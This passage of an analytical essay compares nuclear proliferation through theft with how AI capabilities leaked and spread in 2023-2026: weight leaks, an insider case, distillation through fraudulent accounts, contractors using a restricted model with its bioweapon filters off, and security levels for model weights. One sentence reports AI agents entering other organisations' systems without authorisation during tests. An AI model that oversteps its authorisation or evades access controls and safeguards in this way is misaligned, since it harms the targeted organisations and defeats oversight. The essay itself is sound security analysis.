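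Mistakes with centrifuges also waste much less time and material. Iran lost only some machines and a few weeks to its assembly fault, and a team can keep experimenting until it learns the skill it lacked. It cannot do the same with a complete bomb, because each test uses up fissile material that took years to produce. Los Alamos spent freely on design because its managers knew that the plutonium had cost about a billion dollars. Much of the work of its thousands of staff went into making sure that the first bomb did not fail, so their number is poor evidence of how many people a bomb requires.

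A copied design can also be harder to use than a new one. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that this happened to Pakistan. He writes that URENCO had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and that the plans were incomplete, inaccurate, and did not explain the designers' choices. The stolen design also displaced a Pakistani plan for a simpler machine. Engineers who design their own centrifuge can fit it to the tools they have and will know what each part is for. Citing Kemp, Montgomery says that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took an average of two.

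On those figures, Khan's theft delayed Pakistan by about four years, which is probably an overestimate. Khan's laboratory had a machine enriching uranium well before six years had passed, so the six-year figure must refer to a later, more finished version, while the two-year average may not. Pakistan also had less industry than Italy or Sweden and might not have matched the average. But if a simpler machine was a realistic choice, the theft saved Pakistan much less time than people usually assume, and its main value may have been the list of suppliers.

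Skills that cannot be written down can still spread when the people who have them move. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually had to hire someone from the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it, even though Berkeley had published many papers about it. Iraq's centrifuge programme began in 1987 and made little progress until several German engineers came to help. It then tested a version of an old URENCO machine just before war began in January 1991, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* in Physics Today.

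Hiring foreigners like this was unusual. Carrigan found that successful programmes nearly always relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained abroad, often openly and for civilian work. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American government laboratory. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would leave in large numbers for hostile states, so they paid them to stay at home. The mass departure never happened. Meanwhile, Russia trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactors. Training like this helps explain how countries without stolen designs could have small teams capable of inventing a centrifuge.

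Some of the conflict remains. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason to expect recreating tacit knowledge to be easier than creating it. That fits the bomb, but the centrifuge took Zippe and Steenbeck many years and later countries an average of two. Better machine tools explain some of the difference. So does explicit knowledge, since Iraqi scientists were still using Zippe's 1960 report on his work decades later. Published information seems to have helped centrifuge builders more than MacKenzie and Spinardi's account of the bomb would suggest.

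The two studies also differ on warning time. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that other countries would detect an attempt to rebuild the bomb, especially if the builders had to make fresh fissile material. Kemp says that a secret centrifuge plant is enormously difficult to detect. If he is right, a small team could hide the production of fissile material, the step that was supposed to expose them.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

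Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, only five more than when the Nth Country Experiment began. Many others could have built them. In 2006, the political scientist Jacques Hymans asked why so few states have nuclear weapons when the number capable of building them keeps growing.

Montgomery splits the spread of a technology into four stages. A country has to get access to it, put it to use and fit it into a larger programme, while other governments try to stop it. Spies and smugglers help mainly with access. A country may still lack the engineers or the industry to use what it has, or may have built its programme around a different method.

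Management can be as much of a problem as engineering. Drawing on Hymans's later work and several other studies, Montgomery writes that personal dictatorships seem more likely than other governments to seek the bomb but less likely to get it, because they run their programmes badly. Even Pakistan, which succeeded, let its two nuclear agencies compete and hardly supervised Khan. Governments that seek foreign help, including stolen designs, are often the least able to use it. The Soviet Union under Stalin was an exception, because Beria's management was brutal but effective.

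Bad management explains why countries such as Libya failed to build a bomb, but not why Sweden and Japan went no further than looking into nuclear weapons. Montgomery points to a lack of motive, and Kemp agrees that most capable states seem content to know they could build a bomb if they had to. Building one would risk their trade and alliances. Jenkins credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which by 2014 every country had joined except South Sudan and four that had the bomb. Treaties and alliances may matter more than secrecy for these countries, since most of them could have developed a centrifuge without stealing anything.

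Montgomery goes further and argues that the spread of centrifuge technology through Khan's network slowed proliferation overall, because the buyers got a poor design and their orders for its parts helped Western intelligence work out where to look. North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not bring it forward. Montgomery's argument is persuasive for Libya. Whether it holds for Iran and North Korea, which both built far more than Khan sold them, depends on what they would have done without him.

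## 2023 to 2026: how guarded AI capabilities have leaked

Khan's customers still needed thousands of machines after they had the drawings, but anyone with the necessary chips can run a leaked AI model. In March 2023, many people began using home computers to run a leaked model that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had meant only for researchers.

### Leaked weights

Meta announced the model, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. Meta said the largest of its four sizes was competitive with the best models other companies had described. Researchers could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta had some copies taken down, but it could not delete those on private computers, much as nobody could track down every copy of Khan's digital bomb plans.

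Containment therefore lasted a week. People who downloaded the files had the same model as Meta, although most of them could not have trained the largest version, which took Meta about three weeks on 2,048 of the best chips then on sale. The leak did not give anyone those chips or the staff to train the next model.

In July 2023 Meta released a better model, Llama 2, free for most uses, including commercial ones. If Meta would have done this without the leak, the leak gave the public a Meta model about four and a half months early. But the leak may have influenced Meta's decision, because Meta had less to protect once its first model was public.

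The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had put an old model online. Both Mistral and Meta had already given the weights to outsiders when the leaks happened. The companies with the most capable models usually keep the weights on servers they control and sell only the models' output, so these two cases are poor evidence of how easily their weights could leak.

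### An insider at Google

Linwei Ding took Google's secrets much as Khan took URENCO's, by copying documents he had access to at work. Google hired Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019. Prosecutors said he started copying files in May 2022 and that Google found out only at the end of 2023. By then he had founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models, and had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

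Ding took thousands of pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes the material as hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology. The documents covered Google's chips and the systems that link many chips together to train a model. None of the charges concerned model weights.

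He had therefore taken explicit knowledge about compute. Documents alone would not have let Zhisuan make the chips. Only a few factories can manufacture them, and American export controls limit what those factories may sell to China. Khan got around a similar obstacle through his supplier contacts. The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024, the year after he founded Zhisuan, and there is no public sign that Zhisuan ever built a system like Google's.

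On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Business Today (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found that the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

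Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today reports the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports it as $2,500.

The judge's finding was about Ding's intent, so it doesn't establish how useful the documents could have been to China. A person who steals for his own company can still help his country's industry. To win an espionage conviction in such a case, prosecutors need evidence of his motives, which is hard to find if he has no contact like Harry Gold.

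### Intruders in internal systems

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that the hacker had taken details about the design of OpenAI's technology but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer information was lost and its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

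Nobody outside OpenAI can say how valuable the discussions were. A remark that some approach had failed could save a competitor months, as the wartime finding about graphite would have done for the Germans. But the hacker may equally have read discussions that were out of date by the summer. The public learned of the intrusion 15 months after the staff did, and only because people who knew about it spoke to a newspaper.

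Attackers also target the outsiders that developers work with. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) summarises two incidents disclosed in 2026 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In March attackers stole a key, a kind of password that programs use, and ran up about $600,000 of usage over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because it uses the models so heavily itself. The key gave access only to models that were already public. In May attackers probed METR's systems for a way into more advanced models, but METR found no evidence that they had reached any non-public data.

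### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, requires no break-in. Researchers at Stanford showed in March 2023 that it could cost less than $600. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and trained the smallest LLaMA model on them. In a small comparison, people rated the new model's answers about as highly as the OpenAI model's. The researchers warned that their model still made many mistakes, and such a short comparison would have missed a lot of what the OpenAI model did better.

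The method became a political issue in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on several tests. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but did not publish that evidence. In September, in material accompanying their *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. They said the ordinary web pages they had collected included some answers written by OpenAI's models, so their model might have learned from those indirectly.

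OpenAI could have seen suspicious use of its service without knowing what users did with the answers. DeepSeek's researchers knew what they had trained on but had an obvious reason to deny copying. Without DeepSeek's training data or OpenAI's records, outsiders cannot determine whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's answers.

A year later, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published much more detail. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The shares in the table are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

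| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Abilities it was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Coding, data analysis, using tools and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence. It had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

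All of this is one company's account of its competitors. Anthropic also wanted to influence policy. It supports export controls on chips, and it argued that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, so their progress did not show that the controls had failed. Its figures cannot establish this dependence, because they measure how much the companies queried its models, not how much their own models improved. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, sent by far the fewest queries, although a few well-chosen answers may improve a model more than many routine ones.

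There is better evidence that the method works in principle. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on a company document of that name, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained models on its customers' exchanges with Claude to test a defence. The defence condenses some of what Claude writes, which makes the text less useful for training. The trained models gained clearly less in coding and hacking when the defence was on, so they must have gained something when it was off. The results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the defence "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round it.

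In the same document, Anthropic counts distillation as successful if the copier collects about 10,000 exchanges or more and its model improves at high-risk tasks. DeepSeek collected 15 times that number, but nobody outside the company can check whether its model improved as a result.

It is also unclear how much of this counts as theft. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic describes distillation as a common and legitimate way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models. It complained that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions to copy its models. Some people have little sympathy for American developers because they trained their own models on a great deal of writing without the writers' permission.

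A distiller gets neither the training methods nor the chips, and it needs a capable model of its own. It also has to keep querying the model it is copying, much as Pakistan had to keep ordering parts abroad. Anthropic can close accounts, though it says new ones soon replace them. The campaigns may well have continued after Anthropic exposed them in February. In a second report, which covered misuse up to August 2026, it again accused companies including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

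### Access to restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at hacking. A small group of others began using it at about the same time. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that information hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, an AI training services company, had helped the group. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor.

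Its August risk report confirmed a breach of this kind, probably the same one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had obtained a key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally stop it from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut them off within 90 minutes. They did not take any weights or customer data, or get into the company's core networks.

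Those contractors could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could end their access the same day, which Meta could never do with LLaMA. They could still have kept any answers they got in those two weeks, and Anthropic's own monitoring had not detected the contractors.

The same report disclosed a much larger gap that involved no break-in. Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons ran on none of this traffic because someone had applied a setting meant only for internal use. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting also stopped the filters from recording what they would have blocked, so nobody noticed for eleven months.

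Anthropic later had another of its models search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's staff or from people it had asked to test the safeguards. Employees read the other 62 and found no clear misuse. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, but it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations.

The vendors had vetted the people with this access, but Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about. Somebody who wanted the access could probably have got hired. General Groves had similarly accepted Britain's word about Fuchs, and URENCO's Dutch partner let a contractor decide what Khan would see.

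AI agents also pose a risk that blueprints never did. During tests in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026; Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### RAND's five levels

People usually judge how well a company protects its weights using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND defined each level by the kind of attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

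| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
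| 5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project would rank at level 5, at least in priority, and Groves's defences did not stop it. RAND thought no company could reach level 5 security with the methods available in 2024, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to get there.

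In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic said its protections were meant to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminals, activists and corporate spies. It explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders broadly, as anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access, so Fuchs would have counted as one simply because of his job.

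The company lists ten protections. One, for example, requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights. Lona Cohen could hide Hall's papers in a tissue box, but the weights of a large model run to several terabytes, so limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems make copying them slow and easier to notice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that its public version leaves out caveats about six of the ten protections, but does not identify the six. There is a good reason to withhold the caveats, since publishing weaknesses would help attackers, but without them outsiders can't judge how well the protections work.

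Anthropic also wrote in August that no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet withstand the most capable state hackers. Anthropic has some interest in saying that its competitors are no better, but the outside assessments support the claim. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

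Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). That fits Anthropic's own description of its security, because RAND's level 3 covers insider threats and Anthropic does not claim to stop the insiders with the most access.

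Rosen said that better protection would mean disconnecting systems from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the companies' research. Los Alamos faced the same choice between security and faster research, and let its scientists talk to each other. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the companies could do much more and the government should require them to.

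The weights are also becoming more attractive to steal. Gupta reports that American officials had just disclosed that software from the two companies could break some encryption standards, though the officials said the danger was not immediate or widespread. Anthropic's August report adds that as a developer checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, buying or copying the model's answers becomes more expensive, and stealing the weights starts to look like the better option.

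### Whether a state has stolen the weights

As of December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. American and British investigators identified Fuchs 50 months after he described the implosion bomb to the Soviets. If a theft in mid-2024 took as long to discover, it would come to light in the second half of 2028. Even then, the company might not announce it, just as OpenAI did not announce the 2023 intrusion. An intelligence agency that learned of a theft from a secret source would have reason to stay silent to protect that source, as the readers of the Venona cables did. The Soviet Union had to explode its copy of the bomb to find out whether it worked, and the test revealed the bomb within weeks, but a government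 could run a stolen model on its own computers for years without producing anything outsiders could detect.

The distillation campaigns are some evidence on the other side. If Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax ran millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts and switched to the newest Claude model within a day of its release. It would have had little reason to do that if it already had the weights. This is stronger evidence about MiniMax than about the Chinese government, which might not share stolen weights with a private company, just as Beria kept the stolen papers from most of the physicists building the Soviet bomb.

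## 2023 to 2026: how long AI leads have lasted

An AI developer can lose its lead even if nobody steals its weights, because other companies are working on the same problems and some publish their weights. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long an AI capability stays contained.

### How Epoch AI measures the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In May 2026, Epoch's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson used the index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the world's best model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the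 most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. They counted the time since that date as the day's lag, then averaged the daily lags.

Because benchmark scores are noisy, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, they counted it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag under this rule was four months. It rose to six months when they required the open-weight model to score higher outright.

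The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had come out five months earlier and scored 153.5, so on the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the margins of error on the two scores overlap widely, so on the looser rule Kimi K2.6 could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which would make its lag shorter.

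An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the second analysis covers only five months. The gap grew from about 7 points to 8, and 8 points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These lags only approximate containment times. Epoch starts counting when a company releases a model, although the company has usually had it for some time. It stops counting only when an open-weight model catches up, although a competitor's closed model may have done so much sooner.

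### Hacking, and later readings

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older.

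AISI summarized this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range slightly understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag. In the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new.

AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It also said the results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October Epoch tested a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at the long end of AISI's range. Epoch used different tests, so this may not mean the gap had grown.

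Some reports expected the lag to grow. In November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months and suggested that the lag could reach nine. The United States had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and American developers were making distillation harder. But on 3 December *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

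The table adds two figures. One comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which relied on other organisations' data. The other comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings, and is for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Published | What the tests covered | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
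| December 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 months | AISI |
| May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days for the closer of two models | Raschka |

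An AI model can be only a short time behind another and still be much less capable. Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a widely used index, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. That gap can be consistent with Raschka's 93 days. If the best closed models suddenly improve, an open-weight model that matches the previous best is behind only by the days since the improvement, however large it was.

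### What the lags miss

Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and it notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. A company that kept its best model to itself could be a year ahead without any change in these figures.

Developers can also tune a model to do well on published tests. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, and Epoch thinks this is plausibly because their makers tune more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of test and found that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's estimate of four months would then become nearly eight. The analysis notes that its data are imperfect and that testers often run open-weight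 models through outside hosting companies, which may lower the models' scores.

Other abilities may not appear in any test. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes lack the "generalization magic juice" of closed ones, meaning they cope less well with unfamiliar problems. Anthropic sells closed models, so he has an interest in saying this. He was commenting on AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks, which fits his view. AISI treats that finding as weaker evidence, because it has only a few simulated networks.

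A model that is months behind the best one can still be dangerous, because attackers can use it against computers that have not been updated. When the makers of a web browser fix a security flaw, the fix is sometimes public before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

### A 32-step attack

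AISI's simulated attack, "The Last Ones", shows how quickly one lead ended. A model starts with access to a small corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

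The lead also appeared on other tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing programs that exploit software flaws, although some sceptics thought GPT-5.5 was just as good.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also finished the attack, in three of ten attempts. By then AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished it in six of ten. That version was also the first model to finish a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", so Anthropic had a new lead after losing its lead on the first attack.

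OpenAI did not need to steal anything to catch up. Companies take far longer than 16 days to train and test a frontier model, so GPT-5.5 must have been nearly ready when Anthropic made its announcement. Distillation is an unlikely explanation for the same reason, and because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview. Even perfect security at Anthropic would not have slowed OpenAI, which had similar resources and was working towards the same goal.

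An open-weight model took longer. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. It later published them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Four closed models had done so by then.

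If finishing once is enough, this capability was publicly available less than four months after Anthropic announced it, assuming Moonshot published on time. But Kimi K3 completed only 17 steps on average, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. The best American models were averaging 28.5 by then. The two institutes also tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. CAISI had similarly found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight hacking model at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

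Whether one success in ten should count depends on the consequences of failure. A failed bomb test wastes scarce plutonium, but a failed hacking attempt wastes little money. AISI estimated that a full run of the attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so an attacker could make ten attempts for less than $500 and may not mind if nine fail. However, AISI's simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while failed attempts on a real network might alert someone.

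Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, so Kimi K3 may not be purely Moonshot's own work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is relatively weak at hacking.

### Why old capabilities get cheaper

Followers also catch up because a given level of ability costs less to reproduce each year. Chips do more computing for the same money, and better algorithms get the same result from less computing. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the computing a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

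If both trends continued, the cost of training a model of fixed ability would halve roughly every six months, with estimates ranging from four to ten months. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $7 million two years later, with a range of $2 million to $18 million.

Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 with about a sixth of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. If the computing needed halved every eight months, it would fall by almost exactly that much over the same period. DeepSeek-V3 also scored 7 points higher than GPT-4, so the computing needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen further.

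But individual comparisons can mislead. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about 1 per cent as much computing as xAI's Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, and scored slightly higher. Algorithms cannot have improved a hundredfold in that time. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4's computing speculative, and some developers use much more computing than others to reach the same score. A developer that distils another company's model also benefits from computing that the other company paid for.

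Estimates of algorithmic progress are disputed. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the biggest improvements help large models far more than small ones. If so, costs have fallen more slowly for a developer with a small budget than the average suggests.

Using a model gets cheaper too. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, on tasks that both models solved every time. It paid $12.50 per task for Opus and would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek at advertised prices. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models.

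Falling costs do not necessarily let followers overtake the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford a given capability as it gets cheaper, from a performance effect, where everyone can build something better with the money they already have. If costs fall sixteenfold, a laboratory with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $160 million, but a company with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $16 billion. The company is still far ahead and will probably discover new capabilities first.

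How much that helps depends on the capability. A second country with an atomic bomb could destroy a city even if the first country had better bombs. With hacking, the leader can use its advantage for defence. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar models become available without safeguards. This works only if the fixes reach users in time, a weakness that Epoch's Firefox experiment exploited.

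### Nuclear and AI containment times compared

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives two earlier AI cases, measured on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but did not fully catch up with it.

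The centrifuge row starts with the founding of URENCO in 1971, for lack of a better date. Each of the last three rows starts when the company announced or released its model.

| Capability | First holder | Second party | Containment time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months | Both theft and independent work |
| Atomic bomb | United States | Britain | 87 months | Independent work, after wartime cooperation |
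| Hydrogen bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 37 months | Independent work, as far as anyone knows |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | Britain | 60 months | Independent work |
| URENCO's centrifuges | URENCO | Pakistan | About 7 years | Theft, with parts bought abroad |
| GPT-4's level on WeirdML | OpenAI | Meta, with open weights | More than a year | Independent work |
| LLaMA's weights | Meta | Anyone | About a week | A leak |
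| Finishing "The Last Ones" | Anthropic | OpenAI | 16 days | Independent work |
| Finishing "The Last Ones" | Anthropic | Moonshot, then anyone | 100 days to release | Independent work, perhaps with distillation |

DeepSeek-R1 is not in the table because it did not fully match o1-preview. The last column would also be hard to fill in for R1, because OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

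The companies in the AI rows already had chips and trained staff when the leader succeeded, so the closest nuclear comparison is the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union already had reactors and experienced designers when it built one, and it still took 37 months.

Theft did not always end containment quickly. The Soviet Union took longer to build an atomic bomb with stolen plans than to build a hydrogen bomb apparently without them, and Pakistan took years to use Khan's drawings. Only the LLaMA leak, which released a finished product, ended containment quickly.

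## What the two thefts imply for guarding AI in one place

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI companies need to protect their model weights and secret training methods from foreign spies. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, he calls a trained model "a large file of numbers on a server" and asks readers to imagine the Nazis having an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. He wants something close to a government project, with data centres cut off from outside networks, military-grade guards and staff who accept limits on their freedom to leave.

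### Stolen weights and stolen blueprints

Aschenbrenner's case for guarding the weights rests on a difference between stolen weights and the knowledge that Fuchs and Khan stole. The Soviets still had to make plutonium after they had the implosion design, and Pakistan had to order parts from firms all over Europe, but a thief who has chips can run a stolen model the same day. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry about terrorists getting models this way. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), summarises their plan as tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of dangerous models, and building in safeguards so that the models refuse to help with attacks.

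Comparing a stolen model to duplicate bombs is not quite right, because the model can be used repeatedly but needs chips to run. The United States exploded three bombs in 1945. A thief with copies of all three could have set them off without a factory, but would have had no way of making a fourth.

How many chips a thief needs depends on how they plan to use the model. Running one copy of a model takes much less computing than training it, so a gang that wants to break into one network may need only a few rented machines. But a government that wants to use the model across its economy needs about as many chips as the owner does. Aschenbrenner expects companies to need far more chips for running models than for training them.

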